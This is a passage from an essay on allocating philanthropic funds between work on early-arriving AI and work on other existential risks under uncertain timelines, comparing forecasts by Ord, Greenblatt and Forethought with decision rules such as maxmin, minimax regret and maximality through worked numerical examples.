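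His first model compares the value of a little extra work on each of the two problems by multiplying three ratios: how likely AI is to arrive in each period, how relevant today's work would be, and how scarce work on each problem will have been by the time AI arrives. The second model assumes that work attracts more work, so that a 1 per cent boost today is still a 1 per cent boost decades later. It multiplies the ratio of probabilities by the relative scarcity of work done so far. Colleagues at the institute supplied the estimates.

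| Ratio of early to late | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the period | 0.22 | 0.17 to 1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Scarcity of all work done before AI arrives | 10 | 1.4 to 30 |
| Scarcity of work done so far | 3 | 1 to 10 |

Using the median estimates, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3, so extra work on early AI is about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI. The second gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so work on late AI is about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. Cotton-Barratt thought the two models were opposite extremes and the truth was somewhere between them. He concluded that the two kinds of work were about equally valuable, and leaned weakly towards doing more for the early case.

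The estimates can't support much more than that. Taking the lowest figure for every ratio in the first model gives 0.12, and taking the highest gives 153. Probably nobody held all the extreme views at once, but Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one colleague's estimates to another's could reverse the conclusion. He also warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could change the results substantially.

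Forecasts of AI's arrival have since moved earlier. His early period ran to about 2035. A funder who now thinks AI is as likely to arrive in that period as in the following fifty years would replace his ratio of 0.22 with 1. Early work would then come out ahead in both models, by 15 to 1 and 3 to 1. Those figures are too high if work on early AI has become less scarce since 2015, as the growth of the AI safety field suggests.

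Cotton-Barratt recommended a portfolio of separate efforts for early and late AI. This looks much like a set of buckets, but he sized the efforts by comparing the value of extra work in each. He thought many of the same considerations would apply to comparisons between other existential risks, and the appendix states both models for any two risks.

### Ord's broad timelines

In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives two reasons for a wide distribution. First, well-informed people disagree. Anyone who settles on a narrow range of years must give very little weight to the chance that an equally informed opponent sees things more clearly, although between equals the opponent should do so about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence. Second, the forecasters' own distributions are wide, including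 those of people famous for expecting AI soon.

He suggests that it would be reasonable to mix the distributions of three leading forecasters who disagree. This applies the averaging described above to every year at once. His own forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

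Deferring to other experts makes it hard to defend a credence very close to 0 or 1. But it doesn't settle how wide the resulting probability distribution should be, because someone still has to choose which experts count and how much to trust each.

Ord calls the timelines "deeply uncertain", but uses the phrase more loosely than Lempert and colleagues do. He gives a probability for every period and treats planning as ordinary rational choice under uncertainty. A policy-maker shown such a distribution might reasonably conclude that the forecaster has no idea when AI will come. Ord thinks this conclusion slightly understates the information in the distribution but is much better than naming the median year.

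Ord illustrates how to use such a distribution with a town beside a volcano that has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year. The mayor can't carry on as normal merely because some experts find a quiet year credible. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord adds that the town should prepare an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon and start on earthworks to divert the lava in case it comes later. The mayor can reach this answer without reserving a fixed share of the budget for either group of experts. An evacuation plan costs little compared with a one-in-five chance of losing the townspeople, and the earthworks will help if there is time to finish them before the eruption.

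Ord also recommends hedging against early AI by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would warrant, since it would arrive when people are least prepared. In finance, a hedge usually means accepting a lower expected return to reduce risk, but Ord's hedge doesn't require this. In the square-root example, a credence of 0.3 in early AI gives A 40 per cent of the budget because AI-risk work does so much good in the early case. A's share also exceeds the credence at every other credence in the table.

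Ord thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little. He suspects the opposite of people who already work on AI risk, and fears that some have gone past hedging and are betting outright on early AI. One commenter on Forethought's essay disagreed, accepting broad timelines but arguing that the field is poorly prepared for early AI because too few people are trying to delay it, and because much of the research on problems other than alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend) assumes there will be time to use the results. Ord says he can't see the whole portfolio, so neither claim rests on a count of who is working on what.

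### Projects that might finish too late

Ord's main practical argument concerns projects that take years to have an effect. He estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to its first real influence on readers, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at 1 in 5. If the book is worthless once transformative AI has arrived, it keeps 80 per cent of the expected value it would otherwise have. It is therefore a better choice than a quick project if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good when finished in time.

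Early AI could reduce a slow project's expected value, but projects often differ in value by much more. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview summary, describes a five-year project that might lose 20 or even 50 per cent of its expected value to early AI. It could still easily be the better choice if it would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as a faster project. Even with a 50 per cent loss, it would only have to be twice as good to break even. Disagreement about whether the chance of AI within five years is 0.2 or 0.5 may therefore matter less to the choice than the difference between the two projects.

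There is some reason to doubt the large multipliers, though. Ord's examples include Giving What We Can, which he co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate more of their income. It now has more than 10,000 members. Another example is AI governance, which has grown from one researcher's ambition into a discipline. Both succeeded, but a funder estimating what new organisations achieve on average would also have to include the ones that never grew. The optimizer's curse also applies, since estimates for long and ambitious projects are likely to be especially noisy.

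Ord guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after accounting for AI timelines. That adjustment reflects the risk of finishing too late, but also that AI safety and governance have fewer workers now than they will probably have later, which makes immediate work more valuable. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* says the shortage of workers can matter more than the risk of finishing too late.

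He thinks people avoid slow projects partly because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI arrived just before publication. In the 80,000 Hours interview he rejects this as a basis for decisions, saying that no textbook on rationality recommends it. He is right that embarrassment is a poor guide to expected value. But his objection doesn't apply to the regret-based rules that decision theorists study, because those rules define regret as the good a person failed to do, not as embarrassment.

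Ord proposes that governments and the AI-safety community make sure somebody is covering each plausible period, while individuals do whatever suits their position rather than hedging across every date themselves. A funder is somewhere between an individual and the whole community. If other funders have already put most of their money into preparing for early AI, the next grant for late AI may do more good even if early AI is likely. A foundation that gives each period a fixed share of its budget would miss this unless it adjusted the shares for what others were doing.

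This all depends on where the funder draws the line between early and late. Another commenter on Forethought's essay objected that Ord's milestones are vague and could arrive at different times. Ord replied that he wants to know the deadline by which work on AI must have had its effect. A sharper milestone, such as AI able to do 99 per cent of remote jobs, would be easier to check, but he would then need another forecast of how it relates to the deadline. tlevin (2026), in *Timelines to what?*, goes further and proposes defining timelines more by what people can still do to influence AI and less by what AI can do. That makes sense for grants, but it probably gives A and B different deadlines, because decisions that shape how developers control AI may come years before nuclear arms control stops mattering.

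### Greenblatt's reply

The AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Ord that the distribution should be wide, but thinks most people working on AI risk should focus on scenarios in which AI arrives early. This is partly because he expects it sooner than Ord does. He gives full automation of AI research and development a 25 per cent chance within two and a half years and a 50 per cent chance within five. This milestone is probably easier to reach than Ord's, so the figures aren't directly comparable with Ord's 1 in 5.

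He also thinks work has more leverage if AI comes early, because fewer people will have worked on the problem and it is easier to plan for a world that still resembles the present. He expects early arrival to be riskier and thinks most interventions do more good where the risk is higher. People may also think more clearly about concrete, nearby problems.

Greenblatt also expects work aimed at early AI to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, and thinks work aimed at late AI is less often useful if AI comes early. One reply to him was that an AI company can cite short timelines as a reason to join the race and try to make the technology safe by leading it, and so bring the danger closer. That objection applies to a particular strategy, though, and doesn't count against research that would be useful at any date.

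Ord accepted nearly all of this when the 80,000 Hours interviewer, Rob Wiblin, read it to him. He said he had perhaps concentrated too much on the risk of finishing late and that leverage should count too. But he denied that the argument leads to the same advice for everyone. He said someone with a 50 per cent chance of reaching a senior government post on AI policy by 2035 may do more good by pursuing it than by starting a quick project. He also defended the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's search for a different approach to alignment with stronger guarantees, which could matter a great deal if governments later agree to delay superintelligence.

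Greenblatt and Ord therefore use the same method but disagree about particular probabilities and about which people the advice is for. Each can say what evidence would move him towards the other's view. This supports the claim that a broad distribution can accommodate serious disagreement about dates without a separate budget for each side. It also shows that accepting such a distribution settles little by itself, since two people who do so can still recommend quite different work.

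### Measuring leverage

To compare scenarios properly, a funder has to multiply the probability of each by the leverage a grant would have in it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a research note from January 2026, is an attempt to estimate only the leverage. It considers three dates for the full automation of AI research and development: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

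The leverage of work that reduces the chance of an AI takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without one. Arguments for early AI usually consider only the reduction in risk. But preventing a takeover does less good if a small group then seizes power, or if a war or pandemic ruins the future anyway.

Two contributors, Mia and Will, estimated the second factor by multiplying four probabilities:

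- that no group of fewer than 20 people gains control of nearly all resources
- that no other catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or a great-power war, wrecks the future
- that enough people with sufficiently good values hold power
- that society neither fixes bad values in place nor fails to bargain between different ones

Mia's figures for 2027 are 0.76, 0.97, 0.57 and 0.50, which multiply to 0.21. For 2035 she gets 0.27. Will is much more pessimistic, with 0.044 for 2027 and 0.068 for 2035. Both estimate that the future is better if AI comes in 2035 than in 2027, by about 30 per cent for Mia and 50 per cent for Will. Sudden progress in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power. The note's contributors fear that by 2045 China and other authoritarian governments would have more influence over AI.

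The note puts the advantage of 2035 over 2045 at 55 to 90 per cent. The upper figure seems to be wrong because it relies on a total of 0.14 for Mia's 2045 scenario, but her four probabilities of 0.75, 0.95, 0.55 and 0.40 multiply to about 0.157. Correcting this lowers the advantage on her figures to about 75 per cent but doesn't change the order of the scenarios.

Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover by 1.5 percentage points if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027, and by 1 point if this happens in 2035. On Mia's estimates, the work has more leverage in the 2027 scenario (0.315 versus 0.27). On Will's, it has slightly more in the 2035 scenario (0.068 versus 0.066). Forethought's contributors say that estimates made on a different day could easily have put 2027 ahead, and that the figures themselves are less important than the lesson that both factors matter.

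Mia puts the chance of other catastrophes at 3 per cent in the 2027 scenario and 5 per cent in the 2045 one, and Will puts it at 1.5 and 4.5 per cent. These estimates support the idea that B, the work on pandemics and war, matters more if AI comes late, although both increases are smaller than B's jump from 2 to 8 in the running example. The comparison is loose because the estimates are chances of catastrophe over roughly the next century, and we can infer little from them about how much of the risk a grant made today could remove.

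The note's advice depends on what a person can offer. Experienced researchers and policy-makers who can start at once should probably focus on early AI if they want to prevent a takeover, because skilled people would be the scarce resource. Funders should focus on AI arriving closer to 2035, because projects could not absorb tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. A slower transition would give organisations time to grow and might let funders pay for large amounts of AI labour on safety. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, the note tentatively favours dates around 2045, since humanity is more likely to have avoided a takeover by then, leaving a future for their work to improve.

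In the example, A's payoff of 10 in the early case assumes that the money can buy useful work in time. If the payoff were only 7, A's expected value at a credence of 0.5 would fall from 6.5 to 5, the same as B's.

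## The case for ranges of probability and a single decision rule

A funder who averages credences of 0.2 and 0.7 into 0.45 behaves exactly like someone who was sure of 0.45. Some philosophers and economists think averaging discards information that should affect the decision. They would keep the whole range of defensible credences and use one rule to allocate the entire budget.

The argument for keeping a range is that evidence is sometimes too thin to justify one number. *Rationality of Belief* argues that people often lack the information to form a single prior, so a person can be rational without one. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, describes someone who wants to know whether a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk. Even after a lot of thought, this person can't say that a pause is more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it, or less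 likely, or exactly as likely. Philosophers dispute whether this state of mind is rational, but suppose the funder is in it.

In the running example, a probability distribution over arrival dates comes down to one number, *p*, the credence in early AI. The funder's credal set *C* contains every *p* from 0.2 to 0.7, with no weights attached. Treating all of these values as equally likely would take the funder straight back to 0.45. If a share *x* of the budget goes to A, the expected value is

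*V*(*x*, *p*) = 8 − 6*p* + (13*p* − 5)*x*

Each allocation therefore has a range of expected values.

| Allocation | Expected value if *p* is 0.2 | Expected value if *p* is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to B | 6.8 | 3.8 |
| Half to each | 5.6 | 5.85 |
| Everything to A | 4.4 | 7.9 |

Maximality excludes an option only if another does better at every probability in the set. No allocation is best throughout the range, so maximality excludes nothing here. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls a choice objectively rational if its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's at every probability in the set. It calls a choice subjectively rational if its lowest expected value is at least as high as the alternative's lowest. The funder can always apply the second test because any two allocations can be compared by their lowest expected values.

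### Maxmin expected utility

The rule behind that second test is maxmin expected utility. The funder finds the lowest expected value of each allocation across the credal set, then picks the allocation for which this figure is highest:

choose *x* to maximise min *V*(*x*, *p*) over all *p* in *C*

The standard treatment is *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, by the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986; journal version 1989). To explain Ellsberg's results, they suggested that a person who knows too little about an urn to form one prior considers several and guards against the least favourable.

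The expected value *V* changes by 13*x* − 6 for each unit of *p*. If *x* is below 6/13, *V* falls as *p* rises, so the least favourable credence is 0.7 and the lowest expected value is 3.8 + 4.1*x*, which the funder can raise by moving money into A. If *x* is above 6/13, *V* rises with *p*, so the least favourable credence is 0.2 and the lowest expected value is 6.8 − 2.4*x*, which the funder can raise by moving money out of A. The best share for A is therefore 6/13, or about 46 per cent. At that share the funder achieves about 5.69 whether AI comes early or late, so *p* no longer matters.

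By comparison, the lowest expected value is 4.4 for A alone and 3.8 for B alone. If the best guess of 0.5 is right, choosing the guarantee gives an expected value of 5.69, which is 0.81 less than the 6.5 from A alone. The loss from an even split is slightly smaller.

This caution is different from ordinary risk aversion. If the funder knew that *p* was exactly 0.5, the credal set would contain only that value and the whole budget would go to A, even though the outcome would still depend on the date. So a funder who uses maxmin can still value a gamble with known odds at its average outcome, and the rule departs from expected value only when the odds are uncertain.

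The endpoints of 0.2 and 0.7 had little effect on the answer. Suppose the range runs from *l* to *u*. When A's share is below 6/13, moving money into A changes the lowest expected value at a rate of 13*u* − 5, which is positive if *u* is above 5/13. When A's share is above 6/13, the rate is 13*l* − 5, which is negative if *l* is below 5/13. Any range with the break-even credence of 5/13 strictly inside it therefore gives A 46 per cent, whether the range is 0.38 to 0.39 or 0 to 1.

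A funder who worries about choosing the wrong endpoints may find this reassuring. But years of forecasting work could also narrow the range from 0–1 to 0.2–0.7 without changing the allocation. And if the range is 0.38–0.7, raising its lower end to 0.39 raises A's share from 46 to 100 per cent. The allocation jumps at the same threshold under expected value, but there it happens when the best guess crosses the threshold, while under maxmin it happens when the edge of the range does.

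### Why a mixture can be better than its parts

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive maxmin from axioms, most of them common in decision theory. The distinctive one, uncertainty aversion, requires a mixture of two equally good options to be at least as good as either.

They illustrate ambiguity with an urn of 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportions. A player wins $100 for correctly guessing the colour of the next ball drawn. The chance of winning could be anything from 0 to 1 for a bet on red, and likewise for a bet on black. But a player who tosses a fair coin to choose the colour has an even chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. The two bets hedge each other because one wins exactly when the other loses.

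A and B are related in much the same way, so a funder who dislikes unknown odds has a reason to combine them. Putting everything into A has a lowest expected value of 4.4, and so does putting 15 per cent into A, so a maxmin funder is indifferent between these two allocations. The allocation halfway between them, with 57 per cent in A, has a lowest expected value of about 5.4.

Ordinary expected utility theory rules this out. Under its independence axiom, an option that is better than another stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this ignores hedging, since the third option may offset the weaknesses of one but not the other. They keep the axiom only for mixtures with an option whose outcome is certain, which can't offset anything. They then prove that a person whose preferences obey the revised axioms behaves as if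 applying maxmin to some set of probabilities.

The proof shows that a funder who splits a budget out of aversion to uncertainty can be choosing consistently, but not that a funder ought to be averse to uncertainty. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023) that ambiguity aversion can be a good reason to divide money between charities instead of giving it all to the most promising one.

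### What the worst case includes

The 46 per cent figure is based only on the good this funder does. Someone who cares about humanity's survival presumably cares about the total risk, which depends mostly on things the funder doesn't control. Suppose that, before the funder spends anything, the world is worse off by *d* units if AI comes early than if it comes late. The two cases then balance when A's share is (6 + *d*)/13. If *d* is 7 or more, early arrival is the worse case however the funder divides the money, so all the money goes to A.

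Seven units could be a very small difference. If A's payoff of 10 stands for a tenth of a percentage point of existential risk, 7 units are 0.07 of a percentage point. Greenblatt and others who expect early AI to be more dangerous would probably put the gap much higher. If late arrival is worse by 6 units or more, perhaps because of decades of accumulated nuclear risk, the whole budget goes to B.

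Other people's grants cause a similar problem. Leaving the background risk aside, suppose a second funder has already put an equal budget into A. Even if the first funder spends everything on B, the two budgets together do less good if AI comes late than if it comes early. A maxmin funder who looks at the combined result will therefore give nothing to A.

Background risk and other people's grants don't affect the choice of a funder who maximises expected value with proportional returns, because they add the same amount to the expected value of every allocation. But they can determine which allocation maxmin picks. A funder who uses maxmin to justify a split has to explain why the worst case should cover only the funder's own contribution, and that restriction is hard to reconcile with caring about whether humanity survives.

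### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage proposed a rule in 1951, called minimax regret, that avoids this difficulty. An allocation's regret is the gap between what it achieves and what the best allocation would have achieved. The funder picks the allocation whose largest possible regret is smallest. Background risk cancels out because it is the same for both allocations being compared.

The funder can measure regret as the shortfall from the best allocation for the true arrival date. Putting a share *x* of the budget in A gives a shortfall of 8 − 8*x* if AI comes early and 5*x* if it comes late. Increasing *x* reduces the first shortfall and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *x* = 8/13, or about 62 per cent. Both shortfalls are then about 3.1.

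The economist Charles Manski has used this rule to argue for dividing people between treatments when nobody knows which is better. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) imagines a disease called x-pox that infects everyone and kills anyone who goes untreated. One of two treatments works, but researchers don't know which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everyone the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies, whereas giving each treatment to half the people guarantees that half survive. Manski thinks one could reasonably argue for either policy.

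His formula covers a choice between a familiar treatment, whose result *W* is known, and a new one, whose result lies somewhere between *L* and *U*. The share of people who should get the new treatment is

(*U* − *W*)/(*U* − *L*)

This is the new treatment's largest possible gain divided by the sum of that gain and its largest possible loss. The funder's 8/13 has the same form, because choosing A over B gains 8 if AI comes early and loses 5 if it comes late.

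Manski would revise the shares as results come in. In one of his examples, pupils complete an average of 2.7 years of high school under the existing curriculum, and the average under a new programme could be anywhere from 0 to 4. The new programme should therefore start with 32.5 per cent of pupils, which is (4 − 2.7)/4. After a year, 90 per cent of the first group have completed their first grade, so the average for the new programme must be between 0.9 and 3.9, and its share rises to 40 per cent. The true average turns out to be 3.1, and by the fourth year every pupil gets the new programme.

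A funder gains less from diversifying than the health agency does. Giving each drug to half the x-pox patients shows which one works, but dividing money between A and B shows nothing about when AI will arrive, though it may show which grants are effective. A funder also can't save half of humanity the way the agency can save half its patients, so splitting the budget instead moderately reduces a danger that everyone shares. Manski sees a related limit in climate policy, where governments can vary the rules between firms but the emissions affect everyone.

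Regret measured against the true date has a further weakness, which is that it takes no account of probability. If every forecaster agreed that the chance of early AI was 1 per cent, the funder would still put 62 per cent into A. The remedy is to measure regret in expected value across the credal set:

choose *x* to minimise the largest value, over all *p* in *C*, of [max *V*(*y*, *p*) − *V*(*x*, *p*)]

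Here max *V*(*y*, *p*) is the expected value of the best allocation *y* at credence *p*. At 0.7 the best allocation is all A, and giving A a share *x* falls short of it by 4.1(1 − *x*). At 0.2 the best is all B, and the shortfall is 2.4*x*. The two shortfalls are equal when *x* is 4.1/6.5, or 63 per cent.

This result is so close to 62 per cent only by coincidence. A range of 0.3 to 0.7 would give 79 per cent, and a range of 0.2 to 0.5 would give 38 per cent. Unlike maxmin, this version responds to evidence that narrows the range. It also has no jump, because A's share rises gradually towards 100 per cent as the lower end of the range nears 5/13.

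Under both versions, the recommended split can depend on options the funder doesn't use. Suppose someone proposes a third kind of work that achieves nothing if AI comes early and 9 if it comes late. The funder measures regret against the true date and decides to give the new work no money. But the best result available in the late case is now 9 instead of 8, so every allocation without the new work falls further short there. To compensate, the funder has to cut A's share from 62 to 54 per cent. It seems odd that a rejected proposal should change the split between the other two. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, still focuses on minimax regret, but a funder who adopts it needs to be careful about which options to compare.

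### Less extreme kinds of caution

Maxmin looks only at the least favourable probability. A milder rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, averages the lowest and highest expected values, with a weight *α* on the lowest:

choose *x* to maximise *α* × min *V*(*x*, *p*) + (1 − *α*) × max *V*(*x*, *p*) over all *p* in *C*

When *α* is 1, this is maxmin. When *α* is 0.5, giving everything to A scores 6.15, the average of its worst case (4.4) and its best case (7.9), and no split does better. Above a share of 6/13, moving money into A lowers the worst case at a rate of 2.4 and raises the best case at a rate of 4.1. The funder should therefore give A everything unless 2.4*α* is greater than 4.1(1 − *α*), which happens when *α* is more than about 0.63. A's share then drops straight from 100 to 46 per cent. So even a noticeably pessimistic funder, who puts 60 per cent of the weight on the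 worst case, has no reason to split.

A gentler approach puts weights on the probabilities themselves. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule of this kind. They had in mind cases such as a manager whose experts report different chances of success for a venture, and who has some idea of how credible each expert is. The funder with two forecasting models is in that position. The rule is

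choose *x* to maximise the sum, over all *p*, of *μ*(*p*) × *φ*(*V*(*x*, *p*))

where *μ* is the weight on each probability and *φ* is a function that expresses the funder's attitude to ambiguity. If *φ* is a straight line, the rule gives the same choices as ordinary expected value. If *φ* flattens out as *V* rises, an improvement counts for more under a model that makes the grants look ineffective than under one that makes them look good.

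Suppose the funder gives equal weight to 0.2 and 0.7 and uses the natural logarithm for *φ*. The task is then to maximise ½ ln(6.8 − 2.4*x*) + ½ ln(3.8 + 4.1*x*). At the best share, a small move of money gains as much on one term as it loses on the other:

4.1/(3.8 + 4.1*x*) = 2.4/(6.8 − 2.4*x*)

The solution gives about 95 per cent to A and 5 per cent to B. With a more cautious function, *φ*(*V*) = −1/*V*, A gets 70 per cent. A's share falls towards 46 per cent as caution increases, which is consistent with Klibanoff and colleagues' description of maxmin as the extreme case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

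The allocation depends as much on the weights as on the funder's caution. If the funder puts a weight of 0.4 on the first model and 0.6 on the second, so that their weighted average probability equals the best guess of 0.5, the logarithmic rule puts the whole budget in A. A funder who can't defend a single probability may find it equally hard to defend choosing those weights over equal ones.

The decision theorist Brian Hill raises a more basic objection in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2018). He asks why someone who can put precise weights on several probabilities doesn't multiply each probability by its weight, add the results, and use the total. Refusing to do so is like treating a 20 per cent chance of a 50 per cent chance of a prize differently from a 10 per cent chance of it. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that a 20 per cent guess about which expert is best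 informed is less solid than a 20 per cent chance in a lottery, so it calls for more caution. This fairly describes how many people feel about forecasts, but it comes close to restating the attitude that the funder was trying to justify.

### How the shares respond to the inputs

The table shows A's share under each rule for four ranges, assuming proportional returns. The Hurwicz funder puts a weight of 0.75 on the worst case. The smooth rule uses the logarithm and weights the two ends of the range equally.

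| Rule | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at the midpoint | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Maxmin | 46% | 46% | 46% | 100% |
| Minimax regret, against the true date | 62% | 62% | 62% | 62% |
| Minimax regret, over the range | 38% | 63% | 79% | 100% |
| Hurwicz | 46% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| Smooth | 0% | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Doubt about probabilities can therefore justify giving money to both A and B, even when returns never diminish. This is a concession to people who want fixed shares, but each split here is calculated from the payoffs, the range of probabilities and the funder's attitude to ambiguity. Someone who fixes the shares first can't claim support from these rules without checking that the calculation gives the same shares.

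Lowering A's payoff can lead a maxmin funder to give A more money. Suppose A's payoff in the early case is 7 instead of 10, because early AI leaves too little time to spend the money well. The funder now achieves 2 + 5*x* if AI comes early and 8 − 5*x* if it comes late, which are equal when *x* is 0.6. A's share therefore rises from 46 to 60 per cent, because it takes more money to bring the early case up to the level of the late one. If the funder instead minimises its maximum regret against the true date, A's share falls from 62 to 50 per cent.

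If returns diminish, these rules are hard to tell apart from maximising expected value. With the square-root returns used earlier, the funder achieves 10√*x* + 2√(1 − *x*) if AI comes early and 3√*x* + 8√(1 − *x*) if it comes late. The two are equal when 7√*x* = 6√(1 − *x*), so the maxmin share is 36/85, or 42 per cent. Someone who maximises expected value with a credence of 0.32 in early AI would choose the same share. Someone who saw only the grants couldn't tell whether the funder was unsure about the date or fairly confident that AI would come late.

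The cautious maxmin allocation also loses less: at the best guess of 0.5, it now gives up about 2 per cent of the achievable expected value, compared with 12 per cent under proportional returns. The sudden jump also disappears. If the whole range lies above 0.32, the funder uses its lower end as the probability, so a range of 0.4 to 0.7 gives A 52 per cent.

### Pessimism and the choice of endpoints

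Critics often say maxmin is too pessimistic. Hill gives the example of an urn with unknown numbers of black and white balls. A person using maxmin who allows that the chance of black could be zero will value a bet on black at nothing, whether the prize is a billion dollars or one dollar. That caution may be sensible for the billion-dollar bet, but it looks excessive for the one-dollar bet.

Hill's solution is to let the range depend on the importance of the decision. The more is at stake, the more confident a person should be in a belief before relying on it. *Confidence and decision* (Hill 2013) gives the example of a regional governor deciding whether to allow a factory near some farms. Meteorologists disagree somewhat, but a chance of at most 1 in 100,000 that the fumes will reach the crops seems representative, and the governor approves the factory. A second project would grow genetically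 modified maize on the same land. The chance that its pollen will reach the farms is the same, but the possible benefits and damage are both a thousand times greater. The governor hesitates because the estimate doesn't seem solid enough for a decision with such high stakes.

A simplified version uses an urn of a million balls. The governor knows that at most 10,000 are red, and advisers estimate that there are no more than ten. One bet pays $10,000 if the next ball is blue and loses $1 million if it is red. If the governor trusts the advisers, its expected value is at least $9,989.90. The other bet multiplies both sums by a thousand. At these stakes the governor relies only on what is certain, so the chance of red could be as high as 1 in 100, and the lowest expected value is a loss of $100,000. The governor takes the first bet and refuses the second. Ordinary maxmin can't produce this pattern,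 because it uses the same set of probabilities whatever the stakes.

Hill represents a person's confidence by a series of ranges, each inside the next. The funder might have one that runs as follows:

- 0.5 alone, held with little confidence
- 0.4 to 0.6, held with moderate confidence
- 0.2 to 0.7, held with high confidence
- 0.05 to 0.9, held with very high confidence

A separate function, which Hill calls a cautiousness coefficient, matches each level of stakes to one of these ranges. The funder then applies maxmin, or another rule, to the range matched to the decision's stakes. With proportional returns, the funder gives A the whole budget under either of the two narrower ranges and 46 per cent under either of the two wider ones.

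This also helps answer the objection that the endpoints are arbitrary. If 0.5 is too precise, it is fair to ask why 0.2 and 0.7 are any better. DiGiovanni concedes that the exact boundaries are somewhat arbitrary because the underlying beliefs are vague, but argues that a range is still less arbitrary than a single number. In the example, how much the endpoints matter depends on the decision rule. A maxmin funder needs to know only whether 5/13 is inside the range, so most errors in the endpoints don't change the decision, but a funder who minimises regret over the range has to get both ends roughly right.

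Hill adds that a single range mixes up the quality of the evidence with the caution of the person reporting it. Klibanoff and colleagues make the same criticism of maxmin. If a foundation asks forecasters for a range and they widen it to be safe, their caution influences a decision that belongs to the board. Under Hill's scheme, the forecasters supply the nested ranges, and the board decides how much confidence a decision of this size requires. The forecasters only have to rank their judgements by confidence, for instance by saying they are more confident that *p* is above 0.2 than that it is below 0.6.

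This is a sensible division of labour, and it makes clear who is responsible for which judgement. But the board still has to choose a range, and the theory gives no rule for matching a level of confidence to the size of a budget, so some of the arbitrariness has moved from the forecasters' report to the board's decision.

Existential risk also makes it hard to say what the stakes are. In the version Hill works out in detail, the stakes of an option are the worst outcome it could lead to. For any grant in this field, that is arguably human extinction, so a donor with £50 should be as cautious as a large foundation. If the stakes are instead the difference the money could make, the donor can rely on the 0.5 and give everything to A, while the foundation uses the wider range and splits its budget. That fits Karnofsky's view that diversification makes no sense for someone giving $100,000 a year.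 But then many small donors who share the foundation's beliefs, and whose combined budget equals the foundation's, would put all of it into A.

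## The case for plans that hold up across many arrival dates

Maxmin and minimax regret always pick an allocation, however little the funder knows about the arrival date. On another view, deep uncertainty can leave two options unranked, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good either. A planner who accepts this can still discard any option that does worse than another under every credible forecast, then look for plans that do well under all the forecasts.

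### What maximality allows

Maximality, which excludes only what some other option beats at every probability in the credal set, does the discarding. Suppose the funder is thinking of raising A's share of the budget from *x* to *y*. The expected value changes by

(13*p* − 5)(*y* − *x*)

This is a loss if *p* is below 5/13 and a gain if *p* is above it. The funder's range of 0.2 to 0.7 includes values on both sides of 5/13, so no split beats any other throughout the range. Maximality therefore permits every split, including giving A everything or nothing. A fixed share of 50 per cent is acceptable on this view, but so are a fixed share of 90 per cent and no fixed shares at all.

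A and B are unranked rather than tied, because a slight improvement to one side would break a tie. If A did 0.1 more good in both cases, its expected value at a probability of 0.2 would be 4.5, still far below B's 6.8, so the two options would stay unranked.

In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen defends maximality as a rule for people whose beliefs are ranges of probabilities. Its main attraction is that it doesn't require a preference between two options when some probabilities in the range favor one and some favor the other. Mogensen finds maxmin too restrictive because he thinks that much pessimism may be rational but doubts that it is required. Maxmin can also require someone to pay to avoid free information, which maximality sometimes permits but doesn't require. He doesn't insist that maximality is right, but he knows of no rule that is better overall and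 concludes that we should avoid recommendations that conflict with it.

### Adding an option that doesn't depend on the date

Suppose the funder finds a third kind of work, C, that achieves 6 units whether AI comes early or late.

| Allocation | Expected value if *p* is 0.2 | If *p* is 0.5 | If *p* is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to B | 6.8 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Half to A, half to B | 5.6 | 5.75 | 5.85 |
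| Everything to C | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Everything to A | 4.4 | 6.5 | 7.9 |

C is better than the even split in every column. If *x* is A's share of a split between A and B, the split is worth 6.8 − 2.4*x* at a probability of 0.2, which is below C's value of 6 when A's share is more than a third. At 0.7 the split is worth 3.8 + 4.1*x*, which is below 6 when A's share is less than about 54 per cent. So C beats every split that gives A between about 33 and 54 per cent, at every probability in the range. Maximality now excludes all of these splits, including the even split and the one with 46 per cent in A, which was best under maxmin before C was available.

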